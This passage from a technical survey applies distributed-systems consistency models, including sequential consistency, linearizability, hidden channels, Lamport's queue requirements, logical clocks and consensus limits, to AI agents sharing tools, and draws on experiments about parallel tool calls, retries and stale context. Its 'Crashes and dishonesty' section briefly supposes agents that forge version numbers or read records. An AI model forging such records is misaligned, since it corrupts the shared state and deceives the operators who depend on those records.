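| 10:00 | The support agent writes "Mill Lane", and the call returns | Yes |
| 10:01 | The support agent tells the customer that the address has changed | No |
| 10:02 | The customer emails the shipping agent: "My address is up to date, please send the parcel" | No |
| 10:03 | The shipping agent reads the address, gets "Oak Street", and prints the label | Yes |

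The database's record contains one write and one read, and putting the read first gives a valid order. Perrin's construction would move the read to a time before the write. But the customer sent the email because the write had finished, and the shipping agent read the address because the email had arrived. With those two links included, the write comes before the email, the email before the read, and the read before the write, so no single order fits all three. The parcel goes to Oak Street even though the database is sequentially consistent.

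A linearizable database would have returned "Mill Lane", because the write finished before the read began. It would not have needed any record of the email.

Distributed-systems researchers call a route like this email a hidden channel. It works like a second tool that the database's order does not cover, so it causes much the same problem as the tracker and the chat channel. Other examples are a phone call and a user telling one agent what another has just done. Gotsman and Burckhardt remark that it is normal to assume processors do not communicate this way, but that this assumption is often inappropriate for interactive applications, whose clients have other means of contact.

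Linearizability helps only with reads that an agent makes. If the shipping agent had looked up the address at 9:55 and reused it from its context instead of querying the database again, no guarantee about the database would have changed the label.

### The dispute over ordered messages

Hidden channels were central to a 1993 dispute about whether communication systems should deliver messages in a guaranteed order. Isis, a toolkit for building reliable distributed programs, had a total-order broadcast that delivered the same messages to every participant in the same order. Cheriton and Skeen (1993), in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication*, argued that such ordering had high overhead and was not enough to keep an application's data consistent.

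One of their examples is a factory where two copies of a control program share a database. One copy handles a request to start processing a batch, and shortly afterwards the other handles a request to stop. They update the database in that order, and then each broadcasts what it did. The communication system has no information about the database, so it may deliver "stop" first and "start" second. Total ordering ensures only that everyone receives the messages in the same order, which may be the wrong one. The same could happen to agents that announce their work in a totally ordered log while changing a repository that the log does not cover.

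The hidden channel can also be a physical event. In another example, one process announces a fire, a second announces that the fire is out, and the first then announces a new fire. An observer who receives "fire out" last wrongly concludes that nothing is burning.

Cheriton and Skeen recommended recording the order of events in the data. If each lot's record has a version number and every message about the lot includes it, recipients can sort the messages themselves and don't need the ordered broadcast. In the address example, the support agent could report that the customer's order is now at version 8. If the customer passed that number on, a shipping agent that read version 7 could detect the stale read and try again. This works over any channel, as long as the people involved remember to include the number.

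They applied the same idea to computed data. On a trading floor, a screen may show a new option price next to a theoretical price calculated from the old one. The systems they had designed stored each calculated value with the version of the price used to calculate it. An agent's summary of a document could likewise record which version it summarises.

Ken Birman, who led the work on Isis, thought the criticism unfair. In *A Response to Cheriton and Skeen’s Criticism*, he argued that ordered delivery was never meant to capture every dependency in an application. He saw it as a baseline that programmers could combine with stronger mechanisms, and as part of a larger design that also handled failures and membership changes. On this view, examples with external channels do not invalidate the guarantees the system does give.

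Cheriton and Skeen also appealed to the end-to-end argument, which holds that a lower layer cannot ensure what an application needs and can at best reduce the work of achieving it. According to notes on the dispute from an MIT CSAIL reading group (2013), people often misapply this principle, but hidden channels are almost always present. In *Evolution of fault tolerance*, a retrospective talk, Birman (2015) compared the dispute to the later one about consistency in large cloud services.

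For agents, the two positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange's tone suggests. Birman's defence supports using an ordered log to coordinate agents, but it gives no reason to rely on the log for changes made outside it.

Version numbers and transactions have a similar weakness, which Cheriton and Skeen conceded in a footnote. Someone may pass on a change before the transaction containing it has committed. In their experience this hardly ever caused trouble, because computers were much faster than outside channels. One exception was design systems with very long transactions. An agent's task can easily last longer than an email takes to arrive, so the problem may be common with agents.

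### Regular sequential consistency

Helt, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Regular Sequential Serializability and Regular Sequential Consistency*, propose a condition between Lamport's and linearizability. Regular sequential consistency requires a valid order of all operations in which

- a comes before b whenever a could have influenced b, because the same process did a first, because b read what a wrote, because a message carried the news, or through a chain of such links;
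- a finished write comes before every later write, and before every later read of the same item.

"Later" here means starting after the write has finished. Regular sequential consistency drops some of linearizability's other real-time requirements. When one client reads a value whose write is still in progress, linearizability requires every read that starts after that one finishes to return the new value. Regular sequential consistency lets clients that the first read could not have influenced get the old value until the write finishes.

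The database in the address example would have to return "Mill Lane", because the write had finished at 10:00. Suppose instead that the write takes until 10:04 to reach every copy of the database. At 10:01 a third agent reads "Mill Lane" and tells the customer, who emails the shipping agent. If the database has no information about these messages, the shipping agent may still read "Oak Street" at 10:03.

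Helt and colleagues describe the same two cases with a photo-sharing app. If Alice adds a photo and then phones Bob, Bob sees it. If Alice sees a photo that Charlie is still adding and then phones Bob, Bob may not see it for a short time. (One passage in the paper lists the first case as possible too, but the definition rules it out.)

Their main theorem is about invariants, which are statements about an application's processes that are true in every state the application can reach. Any invariant that holds with linearizable services also holds with regular sequentially consistent ones, as long as the application does not need synchronised clocks. They prove this by rearranging the timing of a run, much as Perrin and colleagues do, but without moving the receipt of a message ahead of its sending. Every process goes through the same states in the rearranged run, so an invariant that holds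 there also holds in the original.

One such invariant involves a store and a separate job queue. The app saves a photo in the store and then puts its key in the queue, and a worker that takes the key must be able to find the photo. If each service is sequentially consistent only on its own, the worker may not find the photo, because the queue and the store have separate orders. An agent that saves a report and then queues a review of it for another agent depends on the same invariant.

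Regular sequential consistency is not automatically composable either. If x and y are stored at different services, one client may read a new x and then an old y while another reads a new y and then an old x. To prevent this, every vendor must give its service a "real-time fence", a call that orders everything its caller has done or observed at that service before anything that starts there after the call. Helt and colleagues wrote a library that issues a fence at the old service whenever a client switches to a new one, so application programmers do not have to change anything.

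The software must also support messages between processes, either by attaching information to each message about what its sender has observed or by issuing a fence before sending it. A phone call cannot carry this information, but a fence would still work because it also covers operations by clients that never receive the message. If the third agent's software had issued a fence before replying to the customer, the shipping agent's later read would have returned "Mill Lane". Helt and colleagues warn that a fence before every such reply may be inefficient, depending on the application.

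Helt and colleagues expect the remaining anomalies to be possible only within a few seconds and to go unnoticed in practice. That seems reasonable for people sharing photos. But an agent that starts automatically when a message arrives may read within those few seconds more often than a person would, and may then act on the old value in a way that is hard to undo. The definition also covers only stores with simple reads and writes, while many tools that agents use, such as job queues and version control systems, offer more. Helt and colleagues leave other interfaces to future work.

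### Choosing a condition

The choice depends mainly on how many tools the agents use and how else news can travel between them.

| Deployment | Condition that is enough |
|---|---|
| Agents share one database, have no other contact and do not rely on clocks | Sequential consistency |
| Agents in an equally closed system use several tools in a fixed order and never go back | Sequential consistency of each tool |
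| Agents use several key-value stores and message each other through software that their operator controls | Regular sequential consistency, with fences between stores and support for messages |
| Agents move freely between tools from different vendors | Linearizability of each tool |
| People, emails or synchronised clocks connect the agents' work | Linearizability of each tool |

Many business deployments belong in the last row, because whoever assigned the work usually hears the result and acts on it. An operator can use a weaker guarantee by adding version numbers to messages or placing fences before replies, but then has to find every channel that needs them. With linearizable tools, the operator doesn't need to know about the channels.

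Even then, the operator should check what a successful reply from each tool means. If a tool replies "request accepted" and changes the address ten minutes later, its specification may allow reads in between to return the old address. If the support agent takes "accepted" to mean "done", the parcel can still go to Oak Street even if the tool is linearizable.

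## Which hardware assumptions fail for deployed agents?

Lamport's 1979 paper defined sequential consistency and described how to build a computer that provides it. The design depends on two stated requirements and several assumptions that were too obvious to state for hardware. Deployed agents break most of these. Some failures come from the software that runs an agent's tool calls and are easy to fix, while others are inherent to agents.

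### Lamport's construction

Lamport assumes a computer made up of processors and memory modules. The processors influence each other only through the modules, which rules out hidden channels.

- **R1:** each processor issues its memory requests in the order its program specifies.
- **R2:** each memory module serves the requests of all processors from a single first-in-first-out queue.

Issuing a request means entering it in the queue, so a processor cannot issue its next request until the current one is in line.

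Lamport uses the two-flag protocol to show that R1 is not enough without R2. Suppose process 1's write to x waits because the module holding x is busy, while its read of y goes ahead at an idle module and returns 0. Process 2 then writes y and asks to read x. If the busy module serves that read before process 1's earlier write, process 2 also gets 0 and both processes enter their critical sections.

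We can prove that R1 and R2 together are enough by writing A → B if one processor issued A before B, or if A entered some module's queue before B did. In both cases A entered its queue earlier than B did, so the arrows always point forward in time and cannot form a cycle. At least one single order of all the requests therefore agrees with every arrow. That order keeps each processor's requests in program order and each module's requests in the order the module served them. Every read therefore returns the latest value written before it in that order, which makes the execution sequentially consistent.

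The modules never have to coordinate with each other. A request takes its place in the queue before its processor moves on, which makes each module linearizable, and linearizable objects remain linearizable when combined. The earlier result, that tools which are each sequentially consistent may not be so together, applies to tools without this stronger property.

R1 and R2 are sufficient but not necessary. If an agent platform breaks one of them, this proof no longer applies, but the platform may still be sequentially consistent. Lamport notes that R2 can be relaxed to one queue per memory cell, so a database could queue each record separately.

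Modern processors relax R1 for speed, for example by letting a later read complete before an earlier write. Programmers restore the order where they need it with special commands, often called fences. *How to Make a Correct Multiprocess Program Execute Correctly on a Multiprocessor* (Lamport, 1993) describes one such command, which makes a processor wait until all its earlier memory accesses have completed.

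### Calls issued together

An agent that makes one call and waits for the reply before making the next satisfies R1. But many models can now request several calls in a single turn, and the surrounding software runs them at the same time to reduce waiting. JSON-RPC, a common standard for remote calls, lets a server process a batch in any order.

Whether the calls in one turn have a program order is debatable. *SimpleTool* (2026), a method for faster tool calling, shuffles such calls in its training data to teach the model that their order doesn't matter. Running them in any order would be safe if their order never mattered, but models also put calls that depend on each other in the same turn.

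Khan demonstrated this in June 2026 with LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. ToolNode, its standard component for running tool calls, starts all the calls in a turn at the same time. Khan gave three models five tools for launching a service: create a database, run migrations (changes to the database's structure), load reference data, build a search index, and open the service to live traffic. Each step depends on the ones before it. The prompt did not suggest doing anything in parallel.

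| Model | Turns | Turns with several calls | Of those, effects out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The models wrote the calls in the right order, but the calls took effect in order of each tool's running time. When Khan gave all the tools the same running time, the calls took effect in the right order. In 18 turns, GPT-4o mini requested all five steps at once, and the steps took effect out of order every time. In some runs the system sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

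All 33 transcripts looked correct to a reader because ToolNode returns results in the order in which the model wrote the calls. Khan then replaced ToolNode's default behaviour with a sequencer that starts each call only after the previous one has finished. With this change, none of the 33 turns had effects out of order.

Khan simulated the tools' effects and chose their running times, so 24 out of 33 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. But the framework and the models' calls were real, so the experiment does show that ToolNode does not preserve R1. Because the results differed between models, a company that switches models could start getting these errors without changing its own code. *Tool Executors*, part of the documentation for another framework, Strands Agents, describes a sequential mode for tools whose order matters.

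Parallel reads can mislead an agent even when writes run in order. They cannot damage the shared environment, and *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls them relatively safe. But suppose a worker saves a report and then marks the job "finished", while another agent requests the job's status and then the report in one turn. If the search for the report runs first, it may find nothing, and the status check a moment later may return "finished". No single sequence of all the calls could give those results while keeping each agent's calls in their original order.

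Running every tool call in order may add little time to long coding jobs. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 recorded coding sessions that spent an average of 9,315 seconds running tools. Running calls from the same turn in parallel saved only 54 of those seconds, mostly because fewer than one turn in ten contained more than one call. The slowdown would be greater for research agents that send out many web searches at once.

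TomasuLLM instead speeds up agents by copying a method from processors that execute instructions early but make their results visible in order. It predicts the agent's next calls and runs them in private copies of the files, recording which version of each file they read. When the agent makes a predicted call, the system checks that those versions are still current before releasing the result, and otherwise runs the call again. Calls that it cannot undo or trace wait their turn, much as they would at a fence. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, this made agents 1.31 times as fast, and the system accepted no wrong result in 4,010 audited checks.

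### Calls that time out

Retries break R1 even when an agent makes one call at a time. A processor continues only after its request is in the queue. An agent whose call has timed out cannot tell whether the request got lost, took effect or is still on its way.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and email, over 25,930 runs. When a service carried out the request but its reply was lost, the frontier models almost always checked before retrying, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Typically, the agent looked for the charge, found none and sent it again, and then the original arrived. The agent's read had overtaken its own earlier write, which is the same reordering that lets two processors both read 0 in the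 two-flag protocol.

Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent duplicates if the delay has no known limit. Suppose an agent always completes the job within some time T when its request is lost, which means it must resend the request within T. If the request is only delayed, and its effect takes longer than T to become visible, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen during that time if the request had been lost. It therefore resends the request and creates a duplicate.

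Waiting before checking works if the maximum delay is known. When a request arrived 90 seconds late and the software waited 120 seconds before checking, the request was executed exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even an hour's wait achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys are a better remedy. The agent attaches a key to its request, and the service carries out at most one request with that key. The agent can then resend with the same key until it gets a reply, which restores the confirmation that R1 requires. Offering keys on every write cut Li's overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Keys also help when the network delivers one request twice. This fault led to duplicates in 74% of the frontier models' runs, and an agent cannot notice it because it never sees an error.

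The software should attach the keys rather than leave them to the model. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key along with an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6 chose correctly every time. In Li's tests, software that added the keys automatically raised the rate of exactly-once success to 99%.

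### Services without a single queue

A database on one machine can satisfy R2. Most services that agents use are larger and answer some reads without putting them through the queue R2 requires.

Lamport allows a read to skip the queue only if it returns the value of the latest write still waiting there for the same location. A cache that returns an older value does not meet this condition, and neither does a replica that lags behind the main copy. Replicas may also receive changes in different orders, so two agents that read from different replicas can see two claims appear in opposite orders, and no single order matches what both agents saw. Khan calls this kind of disagreement "split-view" and treats it separately because the main model assumes only one copy of the data.

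Search indexes can also return stale results. In Li's sandbox, ticket searches and the sent-mail folder were two minutes behind. When a reply was lost and the agent checked before retrying, it created a duplicate in 13.4% of runs if the place it checked lagged, and in 0.8% if it was up to date. Agents could create more duplicates with an unreliable check than with none. Across the faults in which a write took effect at some point, frontier models duplicated about 30% of the writes they could check without a key, but only 13% of those they had no way to check, because in most of those cases they asked a human operator instead.

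Reading from the main copy solves these problems when one company runs the service, but not when there is no main copy. If a seller, a carrier and a customer each keep their own record of a shipment, each record may have a working queue, but there is no shared queue for the shipment's status until the three companies agree on one.

### Programs, participants and declared effects

A processor runs a program that exists before it starts, whereas an agent's calls are, as Yu and colleagues put it, "generated rather than fetched". Lamport's proof still holds, because it depends only on the order in which requests were issued, not on where they came from. But Lamport worked out where fences must go from a proof that the program is correct, and nobody can write that proof for a program that a model generates during execution. The software running the agent therefore has to treat every write as if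 the next call might depend on it.

The proof needs every processor to use the queue, though the number of processors can change. For deployed agents, the processors include helper agents that other agents start, people who edit files by hand, and scheduled scripts that run at night. A server must also know which requests come from the same participant, since program order has no meaning otherwise. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, removed sessions in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*), so a server that needs to connect one call with another must now give the agent an identifier to pass back.

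In hardware, the effect of a request is also clear from the request itself, since a fetch reads one location and a store writes one. A shell command may read and write almost anything, and it is not always possible to tell what from its text. Tools can carry labels such as "read-only", but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project treats these as only hints, which software must not trust unless it trusts the server that supplied them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has each call declare which state it touches. A checker then replays the record and flags, for example, a write to something the agent had not read first. This catches agents that misuse accurately described tools, but it could miss a false description.

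S-Bus, the coordination layer that guarantees partial causal consistency, tries to infer what agents read without relying on declarations. It records each shared item that an agent fetches, along with the item's version. It rejects a later write by that agent if any other item in the record has changed since. This method can miss information that an agent uses without fetching it. *S-Bus* reports that the system could not directly observe 73.9% of reads (95,022 of 128,622) on SWE-bench-style tasks with four agents each.

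The 74% figure treats any mention of a shared item's name in the model's output as a "hidden read" if there was no matching fetch. It therefore includes mentions that had no influence on the agent's work and leaves out cases where the agent used an item without naming it. In a later experiment on the same workload, 44.3% of references matched a fetch in the same step and another 55.5% matched a fetch from earlier in the session. S-Bus keeps its record for the whole session, so it had a version number for nearly all of these references. The 74% therefore shows how often agents worked from memory, not how many reads S-Bus missed entirely.

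The higher figure is based on the agents' own claims about which items they had used. A human annotator rejected about half of those claims, so *S-Bus* puts its coverage of reads that affected the output at less than 70%. The method also depends on requests arriving in order, which HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol, does not ensure. If agents use two systems like S-Bus, neither records what they read through the other.

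### A cache that nothing invalidates

In Lamport's computer, memory changes only when a processor writes to it. The things agents read also change when a person edits them, a price moves or a deadline passes. In theory, we can easily accommodate these changes by treating the outside world as another participant and each change as a write, which enters the queue when the service records it.

Processors keep copies of shared memory in their caches, and a coherence protocol keeps those copies consistent. In a common design, when one processor writes to a location, the hardware marks every other processor's copy as invalid, and those processors must fetch the value again. An agent's context also holds copies of what the agent has read, but normally nothing marks them as invalid when the original changes, so the agent can continue to use the old value.

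Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) measured the effect in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, using 40 tasks built from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For each task they put the documents in files and changed at least one important fact, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the false version, the test software restored the true one. The agent could search and read the files again at any time, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the restored files.

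They compared four ways of handling the change, along with a control in which the files never changed:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Alert that a file has changed | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Agent must view the changes before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Concord repairs the context | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
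| Control, no changes | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Concord links each tool result in an agent's context to the file it came from. When the file changes, Concord corrects small differences directly in the context. If the difference is large, it removes the old text and prompts the agent to reread the file. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than making agents view the changes.

The alerts failed mainly because agents ignored them. GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file after an alert, but in only 2 of the 8 where it could see the alert and did not reread the file.

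Sequential consistency allows some of these errors. If an agent answers from old data and has seen nothing newer, its answer fits an order in which the change came afterward. But suppose the agent has seen an alert about the change and still answers from the old value in its context. Sequential consistency forbids this if using a remembered value counts as a read, because the agent has read the old state after observing the change. If only tool calls count as reads, the same run is sequentially consistent even though the answer is wrong. Anyone who promises sequential consistency for agents should therefore specify whether the promise covers values in the agents' context.

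The study does not show how often contexts go stale in normal use, because the test made every change at the worst possible moment. It covered only local files, and Concord detected only changes made through one editing tool. Concord also does not update plans or summaries that the agent has already based on the old value. *Token Coherence* (2026) applies the hardware method more directly, with a central store that notifies an agent when its copy of a shared document becomes invalid. Both approaches require notice of every change, which is much harder to get when another company owns the data.

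Some stale values don't change what an agent does. Khan compared agents' decisions when given an old value and a current one. In a prioritization task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded runs where an agent had read a field before it was filled in, supplying the missing value changed the result for all 43 reviewers and 18 of 33 engineers, but for none of the 100 editors, who were writing their own text. A platform could save effort by refreshing context mainly for agents that judge other agents' work.

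### Crashes and dishonesty

In Lamport's model, processors and memory modules never fail. Real services do, and a backup server that takes over may lack some of the main server's data. The S-Bus system kept its guarantee in all 30 trials in which its lead server failed, but *S-Bus* acknowledges a gap of about 5 milliseconds during which the backup can miss recent entries. Agents can also crash. If an agent crashes after claiming a job, its claim stays on the board, and every other agent correctly reads it and leaves the job alone. Ordering the operations cannot fix that, so claims need an expiry time.

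Lamport's hardware components also have no incentive to send false information. *S-Bus* assumes that agents do not forge version numbers or records of what they read, and proposes signed requests for settings where they might. A signature shows who sent a request, but not whether its content is true. Khan points out that a made-up value can look like a stale read in the record. These assumptions may be reasonable within one company if nobody has tampered with the agents, but when several companies are involved, a participant or the queue's operator may profit from breaking them.

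### Where each assumption fails

| Assumption | Fails inside one company's platform? | Fails across organisations? | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests enter the queue in program order (R1) | Yes, when calls run in parallel or time out | Yes, and the other side may process a batch in any order | Running dependent calls one at a time; idempotency keys for retries |
| Each service has one queue (R2) | Only where caches, replicas or search indexes answer reads | Yes, when several organisations keep their own copies | Reading from the main copy; agreeing on one queue for shared records |
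| The program is fixed in advance | Yes | Yes | Nothing fully; the software can force a safe order for risky steps |
| All participants are known and use the queue | Sometimes, because people and scripts can go around it | Yes | Blocking every other way to make changes |
| Every request states what it reads and writes | Yes, for shell commands and other general tools | Yes, and outsiders' labels may be false | Tracing calls in a sandbox; running untraceable calls alone |
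| Data changes only through recorded writes | Yes, when someone edits it directly | Yes | Recording outside changes as writes |
| Participants' copies stay current | Yes, because agents reuse their context | Yes, unless the owner announces changes | Refreshing or removing old context; checking versions before a write |
| Nothing crashes | Yes | Yes | Backup copies of the queue; claims that expire |
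| Nobody is dishonest | Rarely, unless someone has tampered with an agent | Yes, it cannot be taken for granted | Signed requests, which identify the sender but do not prove the content |

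## How can one order be produced, who chooses it, and what does it cost?

Sequential consistency requires only that some single order fits the results. Such an order rarely arises by chance when many agents share tools, so the system has to produce one while they work. It can send every call through one gateway that numbers the calls, let the participants keep counters, or have a group of servers vote on which call takes each place in the order. The method determines which of two competing calls comes first and what happens when a machine fails.

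### A gateway that numbers every call

A sequencer is a program that gives each incoming call the next number. If it also holds the data, it can carry out the calls in numerical order, so every result fits that order.

If the data is in several tools, the gateway must control when it forwards calls as well as number them. Suppose it numbers a slow write 41 and a quick read of the same record 42, and forwards both at once. The read may return the old value, which doesn't match the numbered order. To prevent this, the gateway has to hold call 42 until the tool has accepted call 41 into its queue. Calls to different tools can still run at the same time, as in Lamport's multiprocessor design, provided each agent's earlier call is queued before the gateway forwards its next one.

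This matters because some calls are very slow. *SPORK* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up agents, reports that the median tool call in a web research benchmark took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took about 70 seconds or longer. A gateway that ran all calls one at a time would make every agent wait for the slow ones.

Some recent agent software includes a sequencer, but only for one agent at a time. In *L3M* (2026), tools, timers and incoming messages post signals to a queue, and only the sequencer writes to the agent's numbered log. It saves a record of each call before sending the call outside the process and adds the result when it arrives, so it can handle incoming messages during a slow call. The log gives the order in which the agent issued calls and received results, which may differ from the order in which the calls took effect elsewhere.

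In *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), each action an agent intends to take gets a position in that agent's own linearizable log. Other programs vote on whether the action is safe, and it runs only if enough of them approve. Agents that share an environment can post messages to each other's logs, but without such a message the logs don't establish whether one agent's action 12 came before another's action 30. A common order would require a common log, or tools that order the calls they receive.

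Even a single scheduler can get the order wrong. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives an example in which process 1 sends a request to the scheduler and then a message to process 2, which responds by sending its own request to the scheduler. If the first request is slow, the second arrives first and is placed ahead of the request that led to it. An agent can prevent this by waiting for the scheduler to number its request before telling anyone about it.

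### Logical clocks

Lamport's own solution orders events without a scheduler, starting from a relation called "happened before". Event a happened before event b if the same process did a and then b, if a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from a to b. If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

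Each process keeps a counter, called a logical clock, and follows two rules:

- it increases the counter between any two of its own events;
- it puts the counter's value on every message it sends, and on receiving a message it moves its own counter past the value on it.

For example, if an agent's counter stands at 4 when a message stamped 9 arrives, the counter jumps to 10. Each event therefore has a higher number than every event that happened before it. Concurrent events can have equal numbers, and a fixed ranking of the agents breaks ties. The result is a single order that never puts an effect before its cause.

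This order is partly arbitrary. Lamport points out that any total order that respects "happened before" can result from some set of counters. A fixed ranking also favours the same processes in every tie, and Lamport describes a fairer version in a footnote, where the ranking changes with the counter. The counters also do not measure time. A quiet process that has not yet received the others' messages has a low counter, so its request may be placed before requests that the others made minutes earlier.

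To share a resource, a process sends a timestamped request to all the others. Each adds the request to its queue and replies. The process may use the resource once its request is the earliest in its own queue and it has received a message with a later timestamp from every other process. Messages between any two processes arrive in the order sent, so no earlier request can still be on its way.

The same method works for any shared service. If every process starts from the same state and carries out the same commands in the same order, their copies stay identical. This approach is called the replicated state machine, and Gilbert and Lynch describe it in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* as one of the most common ways to build reliable distributed systems.

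The weakness is that every process has to reply, and if one stops, the others wait forever. An agent that reasons for three minutes would cause a three-minute delay if the model had to answer each message itself, so the software around the agent has to reply for it.

### Total-order broadcast

A total-order broadcast delivers every message to every participant in the same order, and keeps each sender's messages in the order it sent them. Attiya and Welch build one from counters like Lamport's. Each participant holds an incoming message until it has evidence that everyone's counter has passed the message's stamp, then releases messages in order of their stamps. If no message takes longer than d to arrive, delivery takes at most 2d, because the message needs up to d to reach everyone and the replies with the higher counters need up to another d.

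This version also stops if one participant stops. Systems that must survive crashes use a consensus protocol, which lets several servers agree on one value even if some of them fail. The servers agree on which message goes in place 1, then on which goes in place 2, and so on. Usually an elected leader proposes a message for the next place, and the choice is final once a majority has confirmed it. Any two majorities share at least one server, so a new leader can recover the choices made under the old one by querying any majority. With five servers, the service survives two crashes.

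In normal operation, the order is usually the one in which requests reached the leader, much as with a gateway. The other servers preserve that order if the leader fails, but they don't usually choose it.

### How to make reads instant

Attiya and Welch use total-order broadcast to build shared storage in which reads take no time. A storage program runs beside each participant and keeps its own copy of all the data.

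1. To read an item, the program immediately returns the value in its own copy.
2. To write, the program broadcasts the item's name and its new value, and the participant waits.
3. When a write arrives from the broadcast, every program applies it to its copy, including the program that sent it.
4. When the sender's program has applied the write, it tells the participant that the write is complete.

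The results are sequentially consistent because all the copies go through the same versions. We can number the writes in broadcast order and call a copy "version k" when it contains the first k writes. A read that a program answers from version k goes after write k and before write k + 1, and reads between the same two writes go in the order they happened. Each read then returns the latest value written before it.

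This order also keeps every participant's operations in sequence:

- A copy's version never goes down, so a participant's reads stay in order.
- A participant that has completed write k has a copy at version k or higher, so its later reads come after that write.
- If a participant reads from version k and then writes, the new write has a number above k, because it had not reached the participant's own copy at the time of the read.
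- The broadcast keeps each participant's writes in order.

In the two-flag protocol, one claim is write 1 and the other is write 2. The agent that made write 2 can't look for the other claim until its copy has reached version 2, which also contains write 1, so it finds the other claim and does not start.

The storage is not linearizable. A write may reach one copy immediately and another 200 milliseconds later. An agent can read the new value from the first copy, and 100 milliseconds later another agent can still read the old value from the second. If the first agent posts news of the change in the shared storage, the second agent will have the new value by the time it sees the post, but an email about the change can arrive before the new value does.

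In a second version of the algorithm, writes return immediately, and a read waits only if the same participant's earlier writes are still on their way. A similar design for a job queue lets agents add jobs instantly, but removing a job takes as long as the broadcast.

### The price in milliseconds

Attiya and Welch measure performance by the longest time an operation can take. They assume local computing takes no time and every message takes between d − u and d, so u is the uncertainty in the delay. For example, if d is 100 milliseconds and u is 40 milliseconds, messages take between 60 and 100 milliseconds.

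| Guarantee | Clocks | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential consistency, fast-read algorithm | Not needed | 0 | At most 2d = 200 ms |
| Sequential consistency, fast-write algorithm | Not needed | At most 2d = 200 ms | 0 |
| Linearizability, any algorithm | Not synchronised | At least u/4 = 10 ms | At least u/2 = 20 ms |
| Linearizability, best fast-read algorithm | Perfect | 0 | d = 100 ms |

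The 10 and 20 milliseconds are minimums for any linearizable system, while the 200 milliseconds is what a particular algorithm achieves, so the table does not show that linearizable writes are faster. Kleppmann's *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* reports that Mavronicolas and Roth later raised the minimum for reads to u/2, or 20 milliseconds here. A gateway that holds all the data is linearizable, but every call has to travel there and back, so even reads take up to 200 milliseconds.

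Under both guarantees, even with perfect clocks, the durations of the longest read and the longest write must add up to at least d. The proof uses the two-flag protocol. If a write followed by a read took less than 100 milliseconds in total, both participants could set their own flags and read each other's before any message arrived. Both would read 0, which sequential consistency forbids. An application can choose whether reads or writes wait, but it can't avoid the wait.

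A different argument, called shifting, gives the minimum time for linearizable reads. Suppose that reads always took less than 10 milliseconds and that every message took 80. Participants p and q take turns reading a value, with a new read starting every 10 milliseconds, while a third participant changes the value from 0 to 1. At some point one of them, say p, reads 0 and then q reads 1. Now imagine the same run, but with everything at q happening 20 milliseconds earlier, including the readings on q's clock. Messages to q now take 60 milliseconds and messages from q take 100, and both delays are allowed. No participant can detect the difference, so every read returns the same value as before. But q's read of 1 now finishes before p's read of 0 begins, which violates linearizability.

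With perfect clocks, sequential consistency and linearizability have the same minimum costs. The extra cost of linearizability comes from uncertainty about time.

For most agents these delays are small. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured agent tasks with a median length of 8.1 minutes, of which the model's reasoning took 40–45%. Adding 200 milliseconds to each of 50 writes would lengthen a task of median length by 10 seconds, or about 2%. Database transactions finish in microseconds, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a 200-millisecond delay would be huge for them. Much of the reluctance to use strong ordering comes from such systems.

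The difference in speed between sequential consistency and linearizability is therefore a weak reason to choose sequential consistency for agents, given the trouble that hidden channels cause. The exception is a single tool call that makes many reads. A program that searches 5,000 remote files one after another would take at least 100 seconds longer if each read needed 20 milliseconds, so instant reads from a local copy are worth having. Delays also grow sharply if the system has to order whole tasks, because other agents may then have to wait while a model reasons.

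### When a machine crashes

The figures above assume that nothing fails. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of processes will ever agree on 0 or 1 if even one of them may crash. The result applies when every message arrives eventually but there is no limit on how long it takes, and a process can't tell whether another has crashed or is only slow.

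A state is undecided if both outcomes are still possible. The first step of the proof is to show that some starting state is undecided. Suppose the processes' initial proposals always fixed the outcome. Take one set of proposals that leads to 0 and another that leads to 1, and turn the first into the second by changing one process's proposal at a time. One of these changes must switch the outcome. But if the process whose proposal changed crashes before it does anything, the others have no information about its proposal and must reach the same outcome in both cases, which is a contradiction.

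Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the state undecided. If the network does this forever, every message arrives and no process crashes, yet the processes never decide.

The theorem also applies to total-order broadcast, because processes could use such a broadcast to solve consensus. Each would send its proposal, and all would adopt whichever arrived first.

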